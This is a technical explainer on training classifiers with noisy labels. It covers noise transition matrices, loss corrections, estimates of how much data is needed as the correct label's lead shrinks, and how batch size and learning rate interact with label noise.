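Errors on ambiguous images can also help. Suppose that 60 of 100 similar images show dogs, and the annotator labels all the dogs correctly but mislabels half of the 40 cats as dogs. These 20 errors raise the share of "dog" labels from 60% to 80%, which makes it easier to learn that "dog" is the best prediction for these images. Cannings and colleagues prove that noise of roughly this kind near the boundary between classes can make a nearest-neighbour classifier more accurate than correct labels would.

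### The order of the images survives

In the example with dogs and cats, the probability of the label "dog" rises steadily with *p*. A classifier trained on the noisy labels can therefore still rank the images correctly from most to least dog-like, and only its cut-off is wrong. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) proves this for any two classes, provided that the share of cats among images labelled "dog" and the share of dogs among images labelled "cat" add up to less than 1.

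Their result implies a simple repair when the two classes are equally common. In the example, 65% of all labels would then be "dog" and 35% "cat", and an image with *p* = 0.5 would get the two labels in the same proportions. Weighting each label by the inverse of its frequency, 1/0.65 for "dog" and 1/0.35 for "cat", makes the two labels count equally at *p* = 0.5, which restores the correct cut-off. This doesn't require knowing the noise rates. But if dogs made up only 20% of the images, the same method would put the cut-off at 0.2, because it always treats the classes as equally common.

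### How much error the shift can add

Lugosi (1992), in *Learning with an unreliable teacher*, studied this problem long before the work on deep networks. As Priebe and colleagues restate the result, the error of a consistent method that ignores the noise tends to the Bayes-optimal error multiplied by

1 + 2|ε₁ − ε₂| / [1 − 2 max(ε₁, ε₂)]

Both noise rates must be below one half. With rates of 10% and 40%, the factor is 1 + 0.6/0.2, which is 4.

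Although Priebe and colleagues write this as a limit, it is really an upper bound. The noise changes predictions only for images with *p* between 0.2 and 0.5. On such an image, the chance of an error rises from *p* to 1 − *p*, so it grows by a factor of (1 − *p*)/*p*. That factor is largest just above *p* = 0.2, where it is 0.8/0.2, or 4. On all other images the error stays the same. The total error can therefore be four times as high only if almost all the unavoidable errors come from images just above 0.2. Three cases show the range:

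| Probability of a dog | Lowest possible error | Error with noisy labels | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.9 on every image | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 25% | 34% | 1.36 |
| just above 0.2 on every image | about 20% | about 80% | nearly 4 |

The bound also fits the theorem of Chen and colleagues. If the classes don't overlap, the lowest possible error is zero, so the bound of four times that error is also zero.

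### Correcting for a known transition matrix

Anyone who knows the transition matrix can reverse its effect. In the example, the probability of the label "dog" is 0.4 + 0.5*p*, so *p* is that probability minus 0.4, divided by 0.5. An image with 55% "dog" labels has *p* = 0.3, so the correct prediction is "cat". *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* (2019) builds a nearest-neighbour classifier on this formula, with estimates in place of the unknown noise rates. The ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier does not converge to the best possible error under such noise, because it uses the wrong cut-off.

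Patrini and colleagues offer two ways to build the correction into the training of a network with any number of classes. One of them, forward correction, changes the predictions. The network outputs class probabilities, such as 0.3 for dog and 0.7 for cat. Multiplying these by *T* gives the implied label probabilities, 0.55 for dog and 0.45 for cat, and the loss compares those with the noisy labels. When the implied probabilities match the proportions of the noisy labels, the network's own output must be the true class probabilities. The multiplication is left out at test time.

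Backward correction changes the losses instead, using the inverse of *T*. If ℓ(dog) and ℓ(cat) are the ordinary losses for the two labels, the corrected losses in the example are:

- for the label "dog": 1.2 ℓ(dog) − 0.2 ℓ(cat)
- for the label "cat": 1.8 ℓ(cat) − 0.8 ℓ(dog)

A dog gets the first of these 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, so on average the ℓ(cat) terms cancel and exactly ℓ(dog) remains. For a cat, the average is ℓ(cat). However, a corrected loss can be negative, and the weights become very large when *T* is close to having no inverse. Forward correction did better in the experiments of Patrini and colleagues.

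Both corrections require *T* to have an inverse, meaning that different class probabilities always produce different label probabilities. The correct label doesn't have to be the most common one. With 60% pair flips between two classes, someone who knows the noise rate can swap the predictions. With 50% pair flips in a circle of three classes, dogs are labelled "dog" or "cat" equally often, cats "cat" or "fish", and fish "fish" or "dog". Each class has a different pair of labels, so the pair still identifies the class. The tipping point therefore limits methods that choose the most common label, but the labels can still contain usable information beyond it.

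Patrini and colleagues suggest that large networks should not need correction in principle, and that correction helps by making better use of limited data. That is true for uniform noise below the tipping point and for classes that don't overlap. When classes overlap and noise rates are unequal, correction lowers the error a network can reach with unlimited data. Correction does not stop a network from memorising wrong labels.

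### What noisy labels reveal about the matrix

Usually nobody knows *T*, and noisy labels alone may not determine it. Suppose the clearest dog pictures are labelled "dog" 90% of the time, and the clearest cat pictures 40% of the time. One explanation is the noise in the earlier example, which mislabels 10% of dogs and 40% of cats. Another is that every label is correct, but the pictures are so poor that even the clearest dog picture has a 10% chance of showing a cat, and the clearest cat picture a 40% chance of showing a dog. Both explanations would produce the same data but require different predictions. An image labelled "dog" 60% of the time is more likely to show a cat under the first explanation (*p* = 0.4) and a dog under the second.

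Blanchard and colleagues show that, for two classes, only one explanation remains if the limit on total noise holds and neither class is a mixture that contains the other. For example, the images of dogs can't consist partly of a random sample of cats. The remaining explanation attributes as much of the disagreement as possible to label noise.

A common and stronger assumption is that every class has some images that certainly belong to it. Patrini and colleagues call them perfect examples, and later papers call them anchor points. An image that is certainly a dog gets each label with the probability given in the dog row of *T*. To estimate that row, one trains a network on the noisy labels, picks the image with the highest output for "dog", and uses the network's outputs for that image as the row.

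This procedure estimates an entire row of *T* from the outputs for one image, which makes it fragile. In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) point out that networks often estimate such probabilities badly, and that a large error at one point can make the whole matrix inaccurate. They instead select a group of images for each class. For dogs, they train a classifier to recognise images labelled "dog", apply it to images not used in training, and count the labels among those with the highest scores. A larger group gives more stable proportions but includes more images of other classes. They prove what they believe are the first error bounds for estimates of *T* from a finite dataset. If a class has no clear examples, some error remains however much data there is.

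Their method requires the column condition from the first section, that the label "dog" is more common on dogs than on any other class. The guarantee weakens as this difference shrinks. If the condition fails, the images most often labelled "dog" may be cats, and the method would use the cat row in place of the dog row.

All these corrections assume that noise depends only on the class. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) study what is possible when noise may also depend on the image in unknown ways. For each class, they measure how far its label probability falls below the highest one, and divide this by the same gap in the true class probabilities. They call the smallest ratio the relative signal strength. It equals the margin for an image that certainly belongs to one class, and is zero when the most common label is not the most probable class.

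Suppose the signal strength may be zero on up to 10% of images and is reasonably high on the rest. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that uses only noisy labels has an error rate at least 5 percentage points above that of the Bayes-optimal classifier with two classes, and at least 9 points above it with ten. With unlimited data, ignoring the noise adds at most 10 points to the Bayes-optimal error rate, so no other method can do much better in the worst case.

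This seems to contradict a conjecture by Priebe and colleagues, who expect methods that estimate the structure of the noise to beat methods that ignore it, but the two sides make different assumptions. If the noise depends only on the class and every class has clear examples, we can learn the matrix from the noisy labels and use it to remove the shift. If the noise can take any form, a correction that helps on one dataset may do harm on another, and we can't tell from the noisy labels which dataset we have.

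## How much data is needed as the correct label's lead shrinks

Any positive lead is enough to identify the correct label if data is unlimited, but random variation can hide a small lead in a limited sample. At α = 100, for example, 1,000 labels for similar pictures of a 4 would include about 109 fours and about 99 of each other digit. Each count typically varies by about 10, so at least one of the nine wrong labels will usually appear more often than the correct one.

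### The dataset-size experiments

Rolnick and colleagues trained a ConvNet on different-sized subsets of MNIST. In each series, they fixed α and varied the number of clean labels, which are guaranteed to be correct. At α = 10, for instance, 1,000 clean labels came with 10,000 random ones.

To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50. With the random labels included, the totals are about 22,000 and 510,000. Raising α fivefold therefore required about five times as many clean labels and 23 times as many labels overall. Across all the noise levels tested, the number of clean labels needed grew slightly faster than α.

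Beyond the critical size, accuracy soon levelled off. Rolnick and colleagues conclude that networks reach similar accuracy at every noise level if they have enough data, but their result at α = 100 fits this poorly. If the number of clean labels needed were proportional to α, 20,000 would give 90% accuracy at that noise level. All 60,000 gave only 91%, while networks trained only on clean labels reach about 99%. Either the number needed grows much faster at high noise levels, or accuracy levels off at a lower value.

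They saw a similar pattern on ImageNet with an 18-layer ResNet, at much lower noise levels.

### A label-counting estimate

Much of this growth follows from simple counting. The estimate below was calculated for this comparison and does not come from any of the papers.

Take *N* labels for images of the same kind, and let *p*₁ be the probability of the correct label and *p*₂ that of its closest rival. On average the correct label leads by *N*(*p*₁ − *p*₂). When the race is close, chance typically changes the lead by about √(*N*(*p*₁ + *p*₂)). For the average lead to be *z* times as large as this variation,

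*N* = *z*² · (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Halving the lead therefore roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. The value of *z* depends on the acceptable risk of error, so the fraction gives the number of labels needed as a multiple of *z*².

Arnal, Cabannes and Perchet (2024), in *Mode Estimation with Partial Feedback*, prove a more exact version. They study how many random draws are needed to find the most probable of several classes. If we pick the most common class in the sample, the chance of error after *N* draws falls roughly as exp(−*N*(√*p*₁ − √*p*₂)²). When the top two probabilities, *p*₁ and *p*₂, are close, the squared term is nearly (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²/[2(*p*₁ + *p*₂)], so the dependence on the lead is the same. They also show that no other method does substantially better without extra information about the probabilities. For a 5% risk of error, the formula gives about 190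 labels at α = 10 and about 12,700 at α = 100.

Under uniform dilution with *c* classes, the lead is 1/(1 + α), and the two probabilities add up to (1 + 2α/*c*)/(1 + α). Putting these into the estimate gives *N* = *z*²(1 + α)(1 + 2α/*c*). Only one label in 1 + α is clean, so the number of clean labels needed is

*z*² · (1 + 2α/*c*)

With ten classes, this is 3 units at α = 10 and 11 units at α = 50, a ratio of about 3.7. The measured ratio was 5.

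Part of the difference arises because the formula treats every label as an independent draw, which lets the number of clean labels vary by chance. In the experiment that number was fixed, and only the random labels varied. Fixing it in the formula too removes the 1 and leaves *z*² · 2α/*c*, which is proportional to α and gives a ratio of exactly 5. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because 2,000 and 10,000 are round figures. A network also needs some images to learn from even without noise, which would pull the ratio below 5. Neither version of the formula explains data requirements that grow faster than α.

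The estimate also assumes that the network can already group images of the same digit. At α = 10, such a network would need about 190 labels per digit, or 1,900 in all, but the real one needed 22,000. Most of the data presumably went into learning what the digits look like, which noise also makes harder.

This limitation is clearer on ImageNet. With 1,000 classes and α = 5, the formula 1 + 2α/*c* predicts an increase of only 1% in the data required, because any particular wrong label is rare. If noise noticeably increased the amount actually needed, as the similarity to MNIST suggests, chance variation in the label counts can't be the main reason.

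The estimate helps explain why Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct labels did more harm than adding random ones. In the estimate, *z*² is proportional to the square of the number of clean labels, divided by the number of random labels, so halving the clean labels does as much harm as quadrupling the random ones.

### What a noisy label is worth

Suppose two classes are mistaken for each other at a rate of ε. The correct label's lead is then 1 − 2ε, and the probabilities of the two labels add up to 1. By the estimate, *N* noisy labels are worth *N*(1 − 2ε)² clean ones, so a label is worth 0.36 of a clean one at 20% noise and 0.01 at 45%.

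*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025), a paper about data quality in language model training, derives the same formula from a corrected loss. The correction works like the backward correction of Patrini and colleagues. It divides by 1 − 2ε, which multiplies the variance of the loss by 1/(1 − 2ε)², so averaging out that variation takes correspondingly more examples.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, estimated how many uncorrupted text examples would give the same accuracy as a set with some corrupted labels. They fine-tuned a pretrained network that chooses among named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. A language model had written the 2,818 training examples and their labels. Khan and Misri corrupted 20% of the labels and made their estimate from a curve fitted to runs on smaller, uncorrupted sets.

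| Noise at a 20% rate | Accuracy | Equivalent uncorrupted examples | Share of 2,818 | Share by the counting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 83.5% | 1,098 | 39% | 54% with 3 options, 75% with 12 |
| One favoured wrong option | 79.4% | 455 | 16% | 36% |

Without added noise, accuracy was 86.9%. The estimate correctly predicts that biased noise does more harm, but it understates the harm from both kinds of noise. The measured shares are rough because each depends on a single training run and on the fitted curve. The favoured wrong label was also the one the network already tended to confuse with the correct label, so concentrating the errors on one label may not account for all of the extra harm.

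Noise lowered accuracy more when there was less data. With half the examples, 20% uniform noise lowered it by 5.6 points, compared with 3.4 points with the full set.

### Why a large dataset hides biased noise

In the bias experiment of Rolnick and colleagues, with α = 20 and ten classes, accuracy hardly changed until δ was nearly 1. At δ = 0, the correct label has a probability of 14.3% and the most likely wrong label 9.5%, and the estimated data requirement is 105 units. At δ = 0.9, the wrong label's probability rises to 13.8%, and the estimated requirement is about 12,400 units, more than a hundred times as much.

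Whether this does harm depends on the number of labels. At α = 20, the full MNIST training set has about 126,000 labels per digit. The table gives, for the full set and smaller subsets, the chance that the most common wrong label outnumbers the correct one among all of a digit's labels.

| δ | Requirement, in units | All of MNIST | A tenth of it | A hundredth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | about 0 | about 0 | under 0.1% |
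| 0.5 | 460 | about 0 | about 0 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 3,000 | about 0 | 2% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 12,400 | under 0.1% | 16% | 38% |
| 0.95 | 50,000 | 6% | 31% | 44% |

The amount of data needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − δ)², so with a hundred times as much data, δ can come about ten times closer to 1 before the same harm appears. An experimenter with the full dataset could see almost no effect at δ = 0.9 and conclude that the bias is harmless, while someone with a hundredth of the data would have trouble at δ = 0.5. Rolnick and colleagues did not vary the dataset size in this experiment, so the last two columns are predictions.

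They are also optimistic, because they treat all images of a digit as one group whose labels the network can pool perfectly. At α = 10, the real network needed more than ten times as many labels as perfect pooling would require. If the same were true here, the "tenth" column would describe the full dataset, and the harm should be visible at δ = 0.9, earlier than the experiment suggests.

One possible explanation is that biased noise makes digits harder to identify but easier to tell apart. Under uniform noise at α = 20, the label distributions for 3s and 8s differ only in which label has the 4.8-point lead. At δ = 0.9, each digit also has its own pattern of wrong labels, with shares from 5.2% to 13.8%. A network can use these patterns to learn which images belong together, even if it needs many labels to learn which digit each group represents.

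A shortage of labels doesn't explain every poor result. With 45% pair flips, the requirement is 100 units, and MNIST has about 6,000 labels per digit. The correct label's lead is nearly eight times the typical chance variation, yet the network of Han and colleagues ended at 56.5% accuracy. It therefore probably had enough labels to identify the digits, and the long training is a more likely cause of the poor result.

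### From matching labels to correct predictions

Under Chen and colleagues' bound from the previous section, a classifier's error on correct labels is at most its shortfall in matching new noisy labels, divided by the smallest margin. The bound can be too pessimistic because dividing by the smallest margin amounts to assuming that every mistake reduces accuracy on the noisy labels by the least possible amount.

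Suppose dogs are labelled "dog" 60% of the time, "cat" 35% and "fish" 5%. Calling a dog a cat lowers the chance of matching its label by 25 points, and calling it a fish does so by 55. If a classifier calls 10% of dogs "fish" and gets the rest right, its match rate on dogs falls by 5.5 points. Dividing that by the smaller drop, 25 points, gives a maximum error rate of 22%, more than twice the true 10%.

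Small leads take more data to check because of the division by the margin. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with 99% confidence, a match rate measured on 1,000 held-out noisy labels overstates the classifier's match rate on new data by at most 4.8 points. The table shows how much error against the correct labels could remain undetected if the noise rate ε is known and a classifier matches a share 1 − ε of the held-out labels, which is the best rate possible on new data.

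| Noise, with ten classes | Margin, in points | Possible error with 1,000 held-out labels | Labels needed to limit it to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% uniform | 44.4 | 11% | about 1,200 |
| 45% pair flips | 10 | 48% | about 23,000 |
| Dilution at α = 100 | 1 | no limit | about 2.3 million |

The number of labels again grows as one over the square of the margin. These figures are for certifying one classifier's accuracy. Comparing two classifiers can take fewer labels, because both are evaluated on the same noisy labels and much of the chance variation cancels out.

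Training labels are a less reliable guide than held-out ones because the network has been trained to match them. Chen and colleagues limit the possible difference between the match rates on training labels and new labels, using the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. The limit tightens slowly as the training set grows. With 60,000 labels and a VC dimension of only 1,000, the match rate on new labels could still be up to 88 percentage points lower. For deep networks, the theorem shows that enough data would remove the problem, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how much is enough.

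Chen and colleagues tested the effect of adding data by training a network with two hidden layers of 32 units on points in a plane, with 30% of one class and 20% of the other mislabelled. With very few points, the network's accuracy was poor and varied a lot between runs. With more points, it could still fit every training label, and its accuracy on correct labels was about 75%, the share of training labels that were correct. With more still, it could no longer fit them all, and the share it matched fell towards 75% while its accuracy on correct labels rose towards 100%.

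### When the lead varies between images

For image-dependent noise or overlapping classes, the relative signal strength of Zhu and colleagues takes the place of the smallest margin. For an image that certainly shows a dog, with 60% "dog" labels, 30% "cat" and 10% "fish", the strength is 0.3. For an ambiguous image, each lead is divided by the corresponding true lead:

| | Dog | Cat | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
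| True class probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Label probability, 40% uniform noise | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Lead of "dog", true | | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Lead of "dog", in the labels | | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Ratio | | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The strength is the smallest ratio, which is 0.4 here. Under uniform noise, every image with a single most probable class has the same strength, equal to the margin.

Let *r* be the share of images whose strength is κ or less. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any classifier,

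extra error on correct labels ≤ *r* + (shortfall in matching noisy labels) / κ

The extra error is how much a classifier's error exceeds that of the Bayes-optimal classifier. For images with a stronger signal, the bound on this excess works like the one from Chen and colleagues. For the remaining images, it allows for every prediction being wrong.

If a classifier ignores the noise and matches as many of its *n* training labels as possible, its expected extra error is at most about *r* + √(*V*/*n*)/κ, omitting constants and logarithms. *V* measures the flexibility of the family of classifiers, much as the VC dimension does. If κ falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the same guarantee therefore needs up to 16 times as many labels. Under uniform dilution, κ is 1/(1 + α), so the total number of labels needed grows as (1 + α)² and the number of clean labels as 1 + α. Between α = 10 and α = 50, the number of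 clean labels grows by a factor of 4.6, close to the measured 5, although a worst-case guarantee doesn't have to match an experiment.

The worst-case limits in the previous section (5 percentage points with two classes and 9 with ten, when *r* is 10%) come from a minimax lower bound, which applies to every method. Zhu and colleagues prove it by constructing a group of images, a share *r* of the total, that always get the same label whatever their true class. With *c* classes, any method gets at least (*c* − 1)/*c* of this group wrong in the worst case, which adds *r*(*c* − 1)/*c* to the overall error. On the other images, the extra error cannot in general shrink faster than 1/(κ√*n*).

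Ignoring the noise can come close to this limit only if the family of classifiers includes the best predictor of the noisy labels and is simple enough for the amount of data. Large networks are often too complex for the amount of data. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that methods designed for label noise often beat ordinary training of a whole deep network. They recommend training only a simple classifier on features learned without the noisy labels, an approach they also tested on human labels.

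If every image has a positive signal strength, ignoring the noise eventually gives the best possible classifier. Zhu and colleagues prove that this is guaranteed for every possible overlap between classes only if the noise is uniform, though the noise rate may differ from image to image.

In practice, many images may have a positive but very weak signal. In the earlier example, where the noise mislabels 10% of dogs and 40% of cats, an image that certainly shows a cat has a strength of 0.2, and one with a 10% chance of showing a dog has a strength of 0.125. The strength falls to zero as that chance approaches 20%. When the chance is between 20% and 50%, the most common label is wrong and the strength stays at zero.

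If the chance that an image shows a dog is spread evenly from 0 to 1, 30% of images have no signal, and some others have strengths arbitrarily close to zero. For such cases, Zhu and colleagues guarantee that the avoidable part of the extra error shrinks at least as fast as *n* to the power −1/4, up to logarithms. Halving that bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times when the weakest positive signal is well above zero. The unavoidable part is at most 30 percentage points. In this example it is 9, because many of the affected images are ambiguous and a wrong prediction on them reduces accuracy less.

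### When noise also slows the rate of learning

The counting estimate assumes that noise multiplies the data requirement by a fixed factor. *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (Reeve and Kabán, 2019) shows that noise can increase the requirement by more than a fixed factor when there are two classes with unknown, unequal noise rates.

In the dog-and-cat example, the share of "dog" labels ranges from 40% on images that are certainly cats to 90% on images that are certainly dogs. The midpoint, 65%, is the correct cut-off between the two predictions, so a method can correct for the noise by estimating the lowest and highest shares. This is easy if clear examples are common, and the extra error then shrinks about as fast as it would without noise. But if clear examples are very rare, the method has to estimate the cut-off from only a few of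 them.

Reeve and Kabán illustrate this with a single measurement *x* that is usually near zero. The probability of one class is 1/(1 + exp(−τ*x*)), so with a smaller τ, *x* must be further from zero before the class becomes clear. By their formula, ignoring logarithms, the extra error shrinks as *n* to the power −1/2 if τ is at least 1, but only as *n* to the power −2/7 if τ is 1/4. Reducing the extra error tenfold takes 100 times as much data in the first case and about 3,200 times as much in the second. No method can guarantee a faster rate for problems of this kind.

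## How batch size and learning rate affect learning from noisy labels

Each training step averages the loss over one batch, and at α = 100 a batch of 128 contains on average only 1.3 clean labels. The batch has about 13 images of each digit. On average, 1.4 of these have the correct label and 1.3 have each of the wrong labels, so chance mostly decides which label is most common for a digit in any one batch. Rolnick and colleagues explain how training can still succeed, and their explanation also predicts which batch sizes and learning rates work best.

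### How random labels cancel out

Over many similar images, the average push on a class's score is the share of them labelled as that class minus the probability the network gives that class. At the start of training, a ten-class network gives every class a probability of about 10%. If all pictures of a 4 are labelled correctly, the average push is about 0.9 upwards on the score for "4" and about 0.1 downwards on each of the others.

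At α = 10, "4" gets 18.2% of the labels and each other digit gets 9.1%, so the push is 0.082 upwards for "4" and 0.009 downwards for each other digit. These pushes have the same directions as with clean labels but are exactly one eleventh as strong. The pushes from the random labels cancel on average because those labels favour no class, while the pushes from the clean labels add up.

Rolnick and colleagues conclude that noise reduces the "effective batch size", but they give no formula for it. If the random labels had no effect, a batch of 128 at α = 10 would act like about 12 clean examples. But in a finite batch, the gradients from the random labels don't cancel completely, and what remains can be much larger than the useful signal.

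*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) provides a way to estimate this effect. Its gradient noise scale is the total variance of the gradient between examples, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. This is roughly the batch size at which random variation in the batch's gradient is as large as the average gradient itself. At α = 10, the average gradient starts out one eleventh as long as it would with clean labels. If individual gradients vary about as much as before, the noise scale is 121 times as large, and a batch of 128 gives about as reliable a gradient as one clean example. The paper does not study label noise, and this estimate only covers the start of training.

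### The noisy loss

Rolnick and colleagues also work out what would happen with an infinitely large batch. Let *f* be an image's true class, *c* the number of classes and *ŷ*ₖ the network's probability for class *k*. There are two cases:

- With probability 1/(1 + α) the label is clean, and the cross-entropy loss is −ln *ŷ*_f.
- With probability α/(1 + α) the label is random. Every class is equally likely, so the loss is on average −(1/*c*) Σ ln *ŷ*ₖ, where the sum runs over all the classes.

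Weighting the two losses by their probabilities gives the noisy loss:

*H*_α = −[1/(1 + α)] · ln *ŷ*_f − [α/(*c*(1 + α))] · Σ ln *ŷ*ₖ

The true class appears in both terms. Collecting the terms for each class turns the formula into

*H*_α = −Σ *q*ₖ ln *ŷ*ₖ

where *q*ₖ is the probability that the image carries the label *k*, as given in the first section. An infinite batch of noisy labels is therefore equivalent to training on softened labels. At α = 10, the target for a picture of a 4 is 18.2% "4" and 9.1% every other digit. Label smoothing, a common training technique, uses the same kind of target with much less softening.

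A network that matches these targets predicts the true class at any α.

According to Rolnick and colleagues, more noise in a large batch only shrinks the gradient and does not change its direction. This is exact only while the network gives all classes the same probability. The push on the score of class *k* is

[1/(1 + α)] · (*y*ₖ − *ŷ*ₖ) + [α/(1 + α)] · (1/*c* − *ŷ*ₖ)

where *y*ₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The second part comes from the random labels. It is zero at first, but as the network becomes more confident, it pulls the probabilities back towards equality. At α = 10, the total push reaches zero when the true class has a probability of 18.2%, while clean labels would still push its score upwards with a strength of 0.82. Uniform noise therefore limits the network's confidence without changing which class it prefers.

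### The experiments

To test the explanation, Rolnick and colleagues trained a two-layer ConvNet on MNIST with batch sizes from 32 to 256. Larger batches gave higher accuracy under noise. They then simulated an infinite batch by training on clean images with the noisy loss, and accuracy did not fall as α increased.

This simulation assumes an unlimited number of labels per image as well as an unlimited batch size, so the result doesn't show how much each contributes. In the real training set at α = 100, each image has 101 labels, and for most images the most common one is wrong by chance. Even a batch containing all 6 million examples would include these chance imbalances. The noisy loss instead gives each image labels in their exact expected proportions, so the correct digit is always the most common label.

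The learning rate matters because averaging also happens across steps. At α = 100, one pass through the diluted MNIST data takes about 47,000 batches of 128. If each step is small, the random parts of the updates from many batches largely cancel before they move the weights far. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, 2017) shows that the randomness of gradient descent depends mainly on the learning rate divided by the batch size. Halving the learning rate should therefore help about as much as doubling the batch size, although training then needs more passes through the data to move the weights equally far.

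On CIFAR-10, Rolnick and colleagues trained a four-layer ConvNet at several learning rates and found that the best rate fell as the noise increased. A rate of 1 was best on clean data but became unstable once they added noise. This agrees with the formula of McCandlish and colleagues, in which the best step size is the best size without random variation, divided by

1 + noise scale / batch size

Suppose the noise scale is 100 on clean data. With a batch size of 128, the best learning rate is then 56% of its maximum. At α = 10, the noise scale rises to 12,100 and the best learning rate falls to about 1% of the maximum. Increasing the batch size to 1,024 would raise it to about 8%, so at this noise level the best learning rate grows almost in proportion to the batch size. The optimiser in Rolnick and colleagues' experiments adjusts its own step sizes, so these percentages don't translate directly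 into their learning rates.

A lower best learning rate may have a cause other than a smaller effective batch size. Wrong labels also produce large gradients when the network is confident, which could make large steps unstable. If the smaller effective batch size is the cause, a larger batch should make the high rate usable again. Rolnick and colleagues varied the batch size on MNIST and the learning rate on CIFAR-10, so their results don't show whether one compensates for the other. They also don't say whether they chose a separate learning rate for each batch size on MNIST. If they used one rate for all four batch sizes, the smaller batches may have done worse only because the rate was too high for them.

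### Why biased labels do not cancel

The same calculation works for class-biased noise. The table shows the average pushes for dog pictures at the start of training, when a three-class network gives each class a probability of one third. The last three rows have a noise rate of 40% and the same label proportions as in the first section.

| Labels on dog pictures | Push on "dog" | Push on "cat" | Push on "fish" |
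|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Uniform noise | +0.27 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Class-biased noise | +0.27 | +0.02 | −0.28 |
| Pair flips | +0.27 | +0.07 | −0.33 |

Uniform noise weakens all three pushes by the same factor. Class-biased noise also changes their direction, adding 0.15 to the push on "cat" and subtracting 0.15 from the push on "fish" compared with uniform noise.

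This difference remains with a larger batch or a smaller learning rate. Increasing the number of dog pictures in a batch from 13 to 1,300 reduces the typical batch-to-batch variation in the push on "cat" from about 0.13 to 0.013, but the extra 0.15 stays the same because it is part of the average.

This steady pull does not necessarily cause mistakes. With an infinite batch, the network's probabilities settle at the label proportions, and "dog" is still the most common label at this noise rate. A larger batch helps the network detect the smaller lead that "dog" has over the other labels. Once a wrong label becomes more common than "dog", a larger batch only makes the network learn the wrong answer more reliably.

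When the correct label's lead is very small, most of the averaging has to happen across batches. In Rolnick and colleagues' bias experiment at δ = 0.9, the correct label leads by half a percentage point. A batch of 128 has about 13 images of each digit, so the average lead within a batch is 0.06 labels per digit. They varied the batch size only under uniform noise, so the effect of larger batches on biased noise remains a prediction.

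### Does cancellation explain accuracy on new images?

Cancellation explains how the weights can move in a useful direction when most labels are wrong, but not why the trained network works on new images. *Coherent Gradients* (2020) proposes that this also depends on how the gradients of different examples add up. The sum of 100 equally long gradients is 100 times as long as each one if they all point in the same direction, but only 10 times as long if they are at right angles to each other. The largest changes to the network are therefore those that help many examples at once, and a change that helps with many different dog pictures will probably also help with a new one.

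*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) applies this idea to the results of Rolnick and colleagues. It reports that gradients agree more among correctly labelled examples than among mislabelled ones, so the network learns the correct labels first. It also argues that the mislabelled examples are too weak to interfere even if training continues to convergence. This second claim is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Han and colleagues, in which accuracy on MNIST rose and then fell.

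*Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) objects that the argument holds only at the very beginning of training, because a small set of difficult examples dominates the gradient once the network classifies most examples correctly. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, a correct label pushes the "dog" score up with a strength of 0.1, while a wrong label pushes it down with a strength of 0.9. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that, in a simplified two-class model, correctly labelled examples similarly lose influence during early training while mislabelled ones gain it.

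Bae, Song and Jeong (2024), in *Stochastic Resetting Mitigates Latent Gradient Bias of SGD from Label Noise*, measured this shift in a convolutional network trained on a variant of CIFAR-10 with uniform noise. They separated each training step into the average gradient over the whole training set and a random part that depends on the batch. The wrong labels had a more dominant effect on the average gradient at higher noise rates and later in training. A larger batch reduces only the random part, so it can't remove this effect.

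Even uniform noise consistently pushes a network to fit wrong labels if those labels are fixed. A dog picture labelled "frog" has the same label in every pass. Wrong labels on other dog pictures cancel its effect on what the network learns about dogs in general, but they don't stop the network from learning to link the details of that picture with "frog". If each image has one label and the network is large enough, even averaging the gradient over the whole training set leads towards fitting every wrong label.

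The direction of the two contributions is less clear. Bae and colleagues found that the gradients from correct and wrong labels were at right angles. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reports that they pointed in strongly opposite directions in a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10% noise, while the network was memorising the wrong labels. The paper suggests that memorising wrong labels may therefore be harmful. But a network that has only learned the label proportions would show the same opposition. If 90% of dog images are labelled "dog" and the network predicts "dog" with 90% probability, the correct labels push the dog score up by 0.9 × 0.1 and the wrong ones push it down by 0.1 × 0.9, so the two cancel.

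### When larger batches do not help

Jastrzębski and colleagues found the opposite effect of batch size in networks that had memorised their labels. They replaced 25% or 50% of MNIST labels with random ones and trained a small multilayer perceptron for 1,000 passes, with batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. Among the networks that had fitted at least 99.9% of the random labels, those trained with smaller batches or higher learning rates were more accurate on held-out images.

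The two results are compatible because they come from different noise levels. At α = 100, the correct label leads by one percentage point, and random variation in the training steps can hide that lead. With half the labels replaced at random, it leads by 50 points, so even small batches give a clear signal. More randomness may then help by steering training towards solutions that don't depend on precise weight values, which is the explanation Jastrzębski and colleagues prefer. Increasing the batch size is therefore reasonable advice when the signal is very weak, but not for noisy labels in general.

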